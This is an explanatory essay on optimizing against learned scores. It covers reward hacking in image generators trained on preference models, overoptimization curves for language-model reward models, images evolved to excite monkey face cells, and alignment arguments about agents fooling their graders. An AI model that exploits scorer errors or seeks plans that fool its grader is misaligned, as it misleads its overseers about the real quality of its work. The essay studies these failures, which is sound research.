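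Part of the explanation is the same as for latents. Suppose a portrait's skin texture and loose hairs amount to 10,000 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve. Setting them all to zero gives a smooth face with about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the probability density of a typical portrait, but random sampling almost never produces it. The commenter who expected a normal face from a normalizing flow was therefore probably too optimistic. Karczewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Heli Ben-Hamu and colleagues in which adding a grey patch to an image raised its density under a flow-based model.

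A blurred portrait is a bad example of a face, but its flaws are bland. The search that produced it maximized density and used no face score, so it had no scoring mistakes to exploit.

### Truncation and guidance

Truncation is the simplest form of mild pressure. StyleGAN applies it to the list of 512 numbers that controls the stages of the image:

new list = average list + ψ × (old list − average list).

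With ψ = 1, this is plain sampling. At ψ = 0.7, any two lists are 70% as far apart as before, which makes the faces more reliable but also more alike.

Classifier guidance brings in a learned score. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2021. At every step of the diffusion process, the program adds a push from a classifier that recognises the wanted category:

direction = gradient of log p(x) + s × gradient of log p(category | x),

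where p(x) is the diffusion model's density and s sets the strength. In the ideal case, this draws images with a probability proportional to p(x) × p(category | x)ˢ, which is the exponentially weighted family with s in place of 1/β. Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on ImageNet, with a diffusion model that already received the category as an input.

| Guidance strength | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
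|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision is roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Precision improved up to a strength of 10, while recall fell by half. The overall distance improved at first and then worsened, mainly because the images lost variety.

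An ordinary classifier can improve a diffusion model's images when it only nudges the model, even though searching freely for the image it scores highest tends to produce noise or abstract designs. Other researchers have argued that guidance works because it avoids improbable images. Karczewski and colleagues add that a good sampler must also avoid the most probable ones.

Many current generators use guidance that needs no separate classifier. At every step, the program runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so the everyday output of these systems is not a plain sample. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) kept the default guidance strength of 4 for FLUX.2-dev, and the official settings for Ideogram 4 use 7 for most of the process.

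### Training a generator against a score

Guidance leaves the generator itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes it, so that its ordinary output scores higher. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses a close relative of diffusion called flow matching. Their training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt and generate a group of images, adding random noise along the way so that they differ.
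2. Score each image, subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Adjust the generator so that the steps behind above-average images become more likely and the steps behind below-average images become less likely.
4. In the same adjustment, apply a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original generator. At each step, this divergence grows with the square of the difference between the two networks' predictions.

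Liu and colleagues trained separate generators on three scores. The first came from an object detector, which checked whether a picture contained the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The second measured how accurately a sign in the picture reproduced the requested words. The third was PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. To detect damage, they used other learned scorers, including DeQA for image quality and ImageReward for human preference, to rate images generated from a separate set of prompts.

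| Training score | Penalty | Result on that score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects (63% before) | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text (59% before) | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (21.72 before) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

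Two generators reached 95% on the object test, but one had lost about a third of its image quality and the other almost none. The training score did not reflect this difference. The penalty lowered the final score only slightly, though training took longer.

With PickScore, dropping the penalty did not lower the quality scores, perhaps because PickScore resembles the scorers that produced them, but it did reduce variety. The images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical images for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues describe this collapse and show examples, but do not report a measure of it.

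This is close to the proposal in the 2022 thread to stop updating the discriminator and keep training the generator, since the scorer stays fixed while the generator learns to score higher. The images lost their variety but still looked good with the preference score, while the images themselves got worse with the two narrower scores.

### How quality changes during training

Few studies collect human ratings throughout training, because ratings are expensive. Most use a second learned scorer instead. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the training score and a held-out score, PickScore, rose together at first, but the held-out score later stalled or fell. By then the generator had begun to add people who weren't in the prompt and to drift toward an anime style.

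*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight measures while training a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on different scores. ("Reward hacking" means raising a score by exploiting its errors.) Training on HPS, a human-preference score, raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. The colours became unrealistically strong, and soon after 1,200 training steps the measures began to collapse. Training on an object detector had roughly the opposite effect, producing simple scenes with easily detected objects and lower aesthetic scores.

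With every score Hong and colleagues tried, the generator also produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body blended with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with such a flaw. HPS rated the clean picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), hardly better than guessing, and the aesthetic score did so in 42%. Raising either score therefore didn't steer the generator away from these flaws.

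The generator trained on HPS still improved in some ways. Its realism score on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after training. A generator can exploit a score's errors and improve overall, at least for a while.

Ban and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Arena, have much more human data than academic groups. On Arena's website, users compare images from two unnamed generators and vote for one. The company trained a reward model on about five million of these votes, then trained FLUX.2-dev to score highly on it. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore.

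Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judged versions from five points in training against the original generator. The best version trained on the Arena reward alone won only 51% of comparisons, and the best one trained on PickScore alone won 46%. With Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, the figures were 27% and 33%. The earliest version came after 30 training steps, so the comparison could have missed a brief improvement before that. Otherwise, little or no range of optimization pressure improved the generator in these runs, despite the millions of votes.

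A weaker penalty leads to more severe reward hacking. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes versions of the generator SDXL trained with penalty strengths of 250, 500 and 750 as severely, moderately and mildly reward hacked, respectively, judging by drastic shifts in contrast and colour. The version trained at 2,000 served as the undamaged reference. Comparing methods after the same number of training steps can be misleading, since a slow method may look safe only because it has raised the score less. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) instead compares generators once they have reached the same score, and measures drift and diversity over 64 images per prompt.

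Human ratings, when available, usually evaluate finished generators. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared images without knowing which of three training methods had produced them, and favoured the new method 51% of the time. All three generators had been trained with a reward, so the result does not show that such training improved the original generator.

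### Repairing the score

Ban and colleagues got much better results by combining several scores. They supplemented the preference reward with a checklist, generated from each prompt, that tests whether the picture contains what the user asked for. But training with the checklist also led the generator to add unwanted objects. When one prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A second checklist, for unwanted additions, prevented some of these errors. But when they applied it to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail, so they used it only where the user seemed to want strict adherence.

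They then examined 205 failures and found two faults that the preference reward had encouraged. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it gave a photographic look to pictures that should have been drawings. Detectors for both faults helped or hurt depending on how the score used them. When images earned points for passing the detectors, which gave the generator one more thing to maximize, it won 53% of comparisons with the original. When a detected fault only cancelled an image's positive preference reward, it won 63%.

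Averaging the parameters of two generators trained in slightly different ways raised the figure to 66%, or 57% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. FLUX.2-dev also made a clear gain in votes by Arena's users, rising from 1,133 to 1,202 points on the site's rating scale, which implies that the trained version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points after similar training, a small improvement given the margin of error of 13.

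He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, left the score alone and changed the penalty. In their account, reward hacking happens when images leave the range in which the reward model learned to score accurately. A penalty on every image also blocks good changes, so they penalize only the images whose scores look suspicious. They compute

suspicion = share of the batch that the image beats on the training score − average share that it beats on two other scores.

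An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training score, but only 40% and 50% on the other two, gets a suspicion of 0.5. Penalizing about the most suspicious 10% of images is enough to prevent reward hacking, according to He and colleagues. The method can only catch errors that the other two scorers do not share. It might miss malformed objects, because most of the scorers Hong and colleagues tested were poor at recognizing them.

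He and colleagues also periodically replace the original generator in the penalty with a recent copy of the one in training. This allows more improvement but removes the fixed limit on how far the generator can drift in total.

### The curves for text

The best-known measurements of how true quality rises and falls under optimization come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to avoid the expense. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a small model and checked them with the gold one.

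They tried two kinds of optimization: keeping the best of n answers, and reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d),

where α is the initial benefit and β measures how quickly errors take over. (This β is not the penalty strength.) Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best of n, the peak comes at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

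Keeping the best of n draws moves the output away from the original model slowly as n grows, because the divergence is only log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 draws and fall back to its starting value at roughly 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the gold score using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move much farther from the original model because each step starts from the result of the last.

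Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and after more optimization. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. When the language model being trained was five times as large, it gained less because it began with better answers, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not make the score fall. The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the curves don't show any mistakes it shares with the smaller models.

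### What later studies changed

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the language model at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at that divergence was no better than without a penalty. They warned that this might depend on their settings. For images, however, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with the penalty reached the same 95% on the object test as one trained without it, with far less damage. This may be because getting the number of giraffes right requires little change to the look of a picture, so a penalty can discourage unnecessary changes while allowing useful ones.

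The decline also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

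Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one from a simple model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In the model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n), and choosing it produces a divergence of about log n. A divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

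The data impose a second limit. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about any others, so nobody can do better than pick the best of those 2M. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the two limits together give a gain of roughly

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M).

Pressure beyond log M is useless in this model, and with a real reward model it may be harmful. The benefit of more data also grows very slowly. Doubling the highest possible gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

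Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, slightly more than log M (99.0%) and much more than the square root of M (80%) or M itself (57%). They only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model, so the search stayed within that model's ordinary range, which reinforcement learning can leave.

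Ban and colleagues' results for images also improve slowly with more data. Using their combined score, they trained FLUX.2-dev with reward models that had learned from different numbers of votes. The trained generator won 54% of comparisons against the original with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000, 61% with 500,000 and 64% with 5.6 million. Four points are too few to establish a formula, but in this experiment the win rate rose by about ten percentage points with 560 times as much data.

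### What sets the turning point

For the exponentially weighted family, one can state exactly where quality peaks. As 1/β rises, the averages over the current outputs change at these rates:

- average score: the variance of the score
- average true value: the covariance between score and true value

A variance is never negative, so more pressure never lowers the average score, and a developer who watches only the score can't see when true value starts to fall. True value rises as long as higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and falls when that relationship reverses among the outputs the generator now produces. A good correlation among the original outputs may not last, because selection removes the differences that produced it. At first, some pictures are blurred or badly composed, and these get lower scores and people like them less. Once nearly all the pictures are sharp and well composed,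 the remaining differences in score may come mostly from colour saturation, which a preference score can reward far beyond the level people like.

Where the peak falls therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the scorer. A good generator's outputs already include most of the improvements that a reward model can reliably recognise, which may be why the preference reward alone harmed Ideogram 4 more than FLUX.2-dev. The peak also depends on how much an output must change to improve. Correcting the number of objects in a picture requires only a small change, so a generator can do it while staying close to its starting point.

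Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements can move the peak. If people do this k times along the way, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the best distance and the gain at that distance are both k times as large, because each new reward model allows another climb to its own peak. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some value of k. A GAN's training loop similarly keeps retraining the discriminator as the generator changes.

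All of these remedies need a person or another scorer that can still tell which of two current outputs is better. If the outputs were plans whose consequences people could not judge, nobody could measure the covariance, and the rising score would look like progress both before and after the peak.

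## Evidence from brains and human judgement of faces

One commenter in the 2022 thread guessed that the image that most strongly activates a person's face-detecting circuits would look as strange as a network's. Another replied that cartoon faces may already be such images. Neuroscientists had by then tested similar ideas in monkeys. The images that most excite a monkey's face cells do look strange to people, and exaggerated cartoons are somewhat closer to those images than ordinary faces are.

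### Face cells and exaggerated cartoons

A face cell is a neuron that fires much more for faces than for other things. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, recorded from a small region of the macaque brain where 94% of the cells were face cells. They first compared photographs of faces with cartoons that copied the shape and position of the real features. On average, the cartoons produced 83% of the response to the photographs, while other objects produced 17%. A plain cartoon is therefore a good substitute for a face, but not usually a stronger stimulus.

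Cells often responded most strongly to exaggerated features. Freiwald and colleagues varied the cartoon in 19 ways, such as the size of the irises, the distance between the eyes and the proportions of the head. Each feature had 11 settings, and the program changed all the features at random about eight times a second. A typical cell responded to about three of the 19 features. In 62% of these cases, the response peaked at one of the two most extreme settings, compared with an expected 18% if the peaks were spread evenly across all 11. The extremes reached or passed the limits of real faces. The eyes could nearly merge or touch the edges of the face, and some heads had proportions that no living primate has.

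Most of these responses rose fairly steadily from one extreme of the feature to the other, so the firing rate works like a gauge of the feature. The rate has no natural peak and is highest at whatever limit the experimenter sets. Such a cell helps to tell faces apart, and its low firing rates are as informative as its high ones, so the fact that a grotesque cartoon maximizes its response does not mean the cell is faulty.

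### Images evolved for single neurons

Freiwald and colleagues could find extremes only among cartoons they had designed. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched a far wider range of images, using the neuron's own firing as the score:

1. Start with 40 lists of 4,096 numbers, which a generator turns into pictures of grey textures.
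2. Show each picture to the monkey for a tenth of a second and count how often the neuron fires.
3. Keep the ten best lists, and make 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the old ones.
4. Repeat for up to 250 rounds, which takes one to three hours.

They ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys, and the response to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45. They also compared the best evolved picture with the best natural image they had tried. The difference was significant in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

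Some of the pictures loosely resemble things the monkeys knew. For one neuron that responded strongly to monkeys' faces, the picture was a tan patch with two large black dots side by side and a paler area below. The picture from another recording site resembled a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, although photographs of the real person got a slightly stronger response. Other pictures, including a small black square, are hard to identify. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such images may lie farther along the neurons' tuning axes than anything an animal would normally encounter. They could not tell whether they had found the strongest possible stimulus, or whether a neuron has only one.

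In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested how face-like these pictures are by showing people 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for other neurons. The face cells responded about as strongly to their evolved images as to photographs of faces, but people saw the two kinds of image very differently.

| Image | "There is a face in this image" | Average "faceness" rating (1 to 5) |
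|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

This generator cannot produce a realistic photograph, and the redrawn faces control for the possibility that its crude style alone explains a low rating. When Bardon and colleagues had it imitate photographs of faces as closely as it could, most people still recognised them. The search could therefore have ended at a recognisable face, but it usually didn't. When people described the images evolved for face cells in one word, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, and only 4% wrote "face".

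Across ordinary images, face cells' firing rates correlated with people's ratings, at 0.44 on average. But the evolved images produced some of the strongest responses, even though people rated them close to objects. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because firing rate is a fair proxy for "face" on natural images but becomes a poor one at the top of its range. The proxy probably fails there because face cells respond more to parts than to the whole arrangement. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports this preference for parts in pictures of objects in which people see a face. Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers had a similar weakness, giving high scores to pictures that repeated one element of a category.

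The neurons belonged to monkeys and the judges were human, so a monkey might see a face where people do not. Bardon and colleagues also note that the brain may represent the category "face" in the combined activity of many cells.

### What the generator contributes

These searches could reach only images that a generator trained on photographs could produce. This restriction was loose because, according to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, lists unlike those in the generator's training may produce pictures that do not resemble any object.

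In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) measured how much the choice of generator matters. They ran two searches at once for each recording site, one with the texture-like generator from the earlier experiments and one with BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. In a higher visual area that contains many neurons with complex preferences, the two searches succeeded about equally often (67 and 65 times out of 106) and reached similar firing rates, but the pictures looked quite different. For one site, the texture-like generator produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curve in its neck.

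The neurons' responses apparently depended on a small part of each picture, and the generator filled in the rest. A natural-looking result is therefore weak evidence that a detector has a natural-looking maximum. A realistic generator can also prevent a search from finding images that produce strong responses. In the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, all ten searches with the texture-like generator succeeded and all ten with BigGAN failed.

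### Images made for human face areas

Studies of people mostly use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen across regions that contain huge numbers of neurons. Researchers train a network to predict how a region will respond to a picture, then search for pictures with high predictions. The search may favor pictures for which the network overestimates the response, a possible source of error that the monkey experiments did not have.

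The best-known method is BrainDiVE, from *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023). It uses brain scans of people who each looked at 10,000 photographs to steer a diffusion model toward images with a high predicted brain response, much as classifier guidance steers one toward a category. The model gets no text prompt. The top images for face-selective regions look like realistic faces. A separate network sorted the 100 highest-ranked of 1,000 generated images into five categories. It labelled 61% of them as faces for one participant and 68% for another, compared with 40% and 45% of the photographs that had produced the strongest measured responses.

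So a small push within the range of natural images made faces more common. But the published figures for the top 200 imply that images ranked 101 to 200 were faces more often than the top 100, at 78% and 72%. The difference is small for the second person, so this is at most a hint that the very highest predictions had begun to go to images of something other than faces. Luo and colleagues did not show the generated images to anyone in a scanner, and said this still needed to be done.

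Later work has repeated the result and begun to test it. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE with a different predictor and again got images of the category that earlier research had linked to each region. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) made images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The images had recognisable facial elements, and in both people whose scans it reports, they activated the region significantly more than images made for other regions did. The comparison included only synthetic images, so it does not show whether they activate the region more than a photograph of a face would. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, 2025) extended the approach beyond the visual cortex to the amygdala, where new participants' responses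 were consistent with the predictions.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) removed the generator so that its tendency to produce faces could not explain a face in the result. Their program adjusted a grey image over 3,000 steps to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area while lowering the average prediction for the rest of the cortex. The results contain eye-like regions, nose ridges and outlines of mouths and jaws, in arrangements that vary from run to run. The best one had a predicted response of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 predicted for a portrait photograph.

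This comes closest to the experiment the commenter imagined, and the outcome lies between a normal face and meaningless noise. However, the result is about a model of the brain. Bladon and Bent compared their image with a single portrait and did not measure anyone's response to either picture. They also built the image from coarse patterns only, which rules out the finest noise. When they allowed colour, the search added a fine pink and teal texture over a face that remained recognisable.

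### Gulls, caricatures and attractive faces

Animals sometimes act when a detector responds to the wrong thing. Ethologists call an artificial object that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural one a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks, for example, beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In a classic case that Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck described in 1950, the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

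Such an object can arise by accident. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown and shiny like the females but much larger. A changed environment can therefore expose this kind of error without anyone intending it. This weakens the suggestion, made in reply to Grace's 2019 post, that an AI with an imperfect idea of the good might never come across its worst errors because it is not trying to fool anyone.

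People respond to exaggeration too, though less blindly. A caricature moves a face away from the average:

caricature = average face + k × (face − average face), with k greater than 1.

Caricature reverses StyleGAN's truncation formula by moving a face away from the average instead of toward it. Freiwald and colleagues found that responses varied three times as much across cells for extreme features as for average ones, and predicted that caricatures should be easier to tell apart. In 1987, Gillian Rhodes, Susan Brennan and Susan Carey had already found that people identified caricatures of familiar faces about twice as quickly as accurate line drawings. But when people chose the best likeness, they preferred a much milder exaggeration than the one they recognised most easily.

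Very strong exaggeration may take a face partly out of its category. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reports that such faces activate brain regions associated with objects.

Attractiveness is a closer parallel to a value, because it concerns what people like and not only what they recognise. In *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness* (1994), David Perrett, Keith May and Sakiko Yoshikawa blended photographs of 60 women into an average face, then blended the 15 that raters had found most attractive. People preferred the second blend, and liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the average by 50%. The most typical face was therefore not the one people found most attractive, and sampling typical faces would not be the way to find that one.

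That experiment tested a modest exaggeration in one direction. The preferred faces still looked like faces, and nobody would expect the preference to hold at an exaggeration of 5,000%.

### Image changes that sway people

Human judgement also shares some weaknesses with artificial networks. In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein described an experiment in which people saw two images, neither of a cat, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Subtle changes had made computer vision systems classify one image as a cat and the other as a truck. Changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 shifted people's choices by 2 to 3% toward the image the systems classified as a cat, and larger changes had a larger effect.

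The effect is real but weak. A change of similar size can make a network classify a bear as a truck with high confidence, whereas these participants picked the "cat" only slightly more often than chance. A forced choice can also reveal an influence much smaller than it would take to make someone mistake one animal for another. The larger changes made by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, described above, did make people give wrong answers, but people saw those pictures for less than a second.

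Both experiments probably understate how strongly a search could affect people, because the changes were chosen to fool networks and then tested on people. A search that used people's own responses as its score might find stronger effects. Sohl-Dickstein takes this as a warning that AI systems might one day produce images, sound and text that manipulate particular people.

### One detector and a person's judgement

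Macaques process faces partly with cells that respond as strongly to unrecognisable patches as to a face. An odd-looking highest-scoring image is therefore weak evidence that a network's concept of a face is defective, or alien in a way that biological concepts are not. It may show only that the score, like the cells' response, helps to separate faces from other things in ordinary surroundings, which is all that training or evolution required.

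This does not answer Soares, whose standard was whether the image looks like a face to humans. People easily applied that standard to the evolved images and rated them 1.6 out of 5. A face cell's response does not determine what a person calls a face, so people can reject images that exploit their face cells. An agent whose goal was to make one such cell fire would have nothing to make it reject those images, like the gull chick that keeps pecking at the rod.

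It is thus fair to compare a learned value with a person's considered judgement. The image that someone would choose as the best face after full reflection cannot, by definition, look wrong to that person after full reflection. The risk is that a search finds images that mislead people before they have reflected, or that mislead them in ways reflection fails to correct. The experiments with subtle changes show that images can mislead people to a small degree before they reflect, but provide little evidence about whether reflection corrects the error.

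Searches that people guided themselves provide some encouraging evidence. On PicBreeder, visitors' choices led to recognisable pictures, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers mostly led to abstract designs. But the visitors could change their aim along the way, and a person can make far fewer choices than a program.

It would help to know what lets people reject images that their face cells may respond to strongly. Having many detectors is not enough, because the search still succeeded when Ponce and colleagues evolved images for the average response of arrays of up to 32 recording sites. When the sites had similar preferences, the images contained the same motifs as those evolved for single sites. A check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the detector and the search is not also optimizing for it. Human judgement met the second condition in the monkey experiments, because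 the search optimized for a neuron's response and people saw the results afterwards. Human judgement may be safer still in ordinary life if, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued, people do not seek to maximize their own concepts' responses.

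## Arguments about whether a powerful agent would maximize a learned value

Searching for the highest-scoring image often gives bad results, but that search happens only because a researcher starts it. Whether a powerful agent would search for whatever scores highest on its own values is a separate question, and most of the arguments about it date from the months after Grace's 2022 post.

### Doing what nobody has done

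Soares had asserted that AI systems that do not optimize "won't matter". Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein supported this claim in their point-by-point reply to Grace's post. They argued that people will want AI systems to do things that nobody can do now, such as preventing all diseases. A sampler can copy an existing distribution, which is why face generators work, but no collection of superhuman plans exists for it to copy. Jenner and Treutlein expected that scoring plans and searching for one with a high score would fail with current systems, just as they thought the image that a face discriminator rates highest would not be a face. They saw no other obvious way to extend the example of faces to superhuman performance.

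Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it brings about some outcome fairly reliably, whether or not it maximizes anything internally. They argue that if a system reliably achieves an outcome that all of humanity has failed to achieve, it must have found a route that people missed. They expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, an election is harder to win once the other party has an AI that places advertisements extremely well. They think it doesn't help if the AI only suggests plans for people to carry out, because the AI and the people together still take the new route.

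An unprecedented result can consist of ordinary steps, which weakens the claim that there is nothing to copy. If a proof takes 100 steps and a good mathematician gets each one right 90% of the time, about one attempt in 38,000 will succeed. A machine that proposes steps the way mathematicians do and discards the wrong ones would succeed almost every time, even though a person might have written any single line of the result.

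But throwing away the wrong steps requires a score. In mathematics, proof-checking software provides a score that is right on every input, so the 2ε bound on a maximizer's loss is zero and a program can safely search without limit. No such checker exists for medical treatments or economic policies. Jenner and Treutlein's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that go beyond human practice and have results that people cannot check.

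In a related argument, Erdil said that an AI that imitates people, by learning which actions they would take in each situation, may work faster and more cheaply than they do but won't come up with a good plan that no person would think of. It will also repeat people's mistakes. Developers could train it further with rewards while keeping it close to human behaviour, which is the idea behind quantilizers. Erdil objected that a person might try to build a maximizer, so an AI kept close to human behaviour might try it too.

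Erdil's worry that an AI might learn what looks good to its judges also applies to imitating human actions, because a system that predicts human actions in every situation must already model people in detail. The worry doesn't apply to imitating photographs, since drawing a face is much simpler than modelling the people who will judge the drawing.

Realistic faces therefore did not reassure Erdil, because they show that machine learning can learn complicated things, and nobody would need to worry about it if it couldn't. In the comments on the recorded conversation with Fernandez, Jacob Cannell replied that many people in 2007 had assumed machine learning couldn't learn such things. Cannell thought that good pattern recognition had arrived much earlier than expected, and that this was mostly good news because safety is largely a matter of recognising bad plans.

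### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* and related essays from late 2022, Turner agrees that searching for the highest score ends badly. Turner is 95% confident that, for real-world tasks, some inputs score highly but are unrelated to what the designers were trying to measure, but denies that an agent with values has to search for such inputs.

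The argument starts from a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts, say, how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training makes the actor care only about the grader's output, diamonds will matter to it only while making them is the best way to get a high grade, and it will look for plans that fool the grader. An agent that wants diamonds may also predict how many each plan will produce and choose one with a high prediction. But it would see a plan that produces no diamonds as a failure, even if the prediction was high.

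Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. In one version the child comes to care about working hard, and in another the child cares about doing whatever the mother would rate as working hard. The two behave alike at first. As the second child grows cleverer, however, the child learns that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves being near the gym. Later the child discovers that a series of scribbles on a blackboard, combined with a tilt of the head, makes a mental model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to make the scribbles, because they aren't hard work.

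Turner objects to a trained agent that has the grade as its goal, but not to grading an AI during training. Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue.

Turner points out that nobody knows how to write a score that is safe to maximize, even for a simple goal such as moving one strawberry onto a plate. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, simple goals should be much easier, so Turner concludes that the trouble lies in maximizing scores. The difficulty with simple goals supports this conclusion, but someone who thinks powerful agents will inevitably maximize would expect the same difficulty and be much more pessimistic because of it.

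### What a value does in a mind

Turner describes a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in particular situations. Someone who values candy reaches for it when it is in view and makes plans to get some when hungry. They would still like candy if one of these influences were removed or several were weakened. On this account, the brain contains no candy score that the person could maximize to get candy, and a stimulus that made the relevant neurons fire as fast as possible would probably have little to do with candy. The images evolved to excite monkeys' face cells are consistent with this, since they excited the cells without looking like faces to people.

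Turner adds that people compare few plans at a time, so their errors of judgement stay small. If all plans are equally good and the errors in rating them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. A mind that considers a few sensible plans will sometimes choose badly, but will seldom come across a plan that it enormously overrates.

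An agent that can think about its own thinking has a further protection. It can predict that studying some plans, such as simulating a hostile and very persuasive intelligence, would convince it that the plan is good without getting it any diamonds. It therefore rates studying such a plan low, even though it would rate the plan itself very high after studying it. Vivek Hebbar, who discussed these ideas with Turner, gave a similar example in which an agent that knows its judgement is fallible considers "search everywhere for whatever I would rate highest" a bad plan.

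Turner sketched a planner of this kind in code. It starts with an empty plan, and a learned model generates five possible changes. The planner accepts the first change that raises its predicted number of diamonds, then has the model generate more. When none of the changes helps, it carries out the plan.

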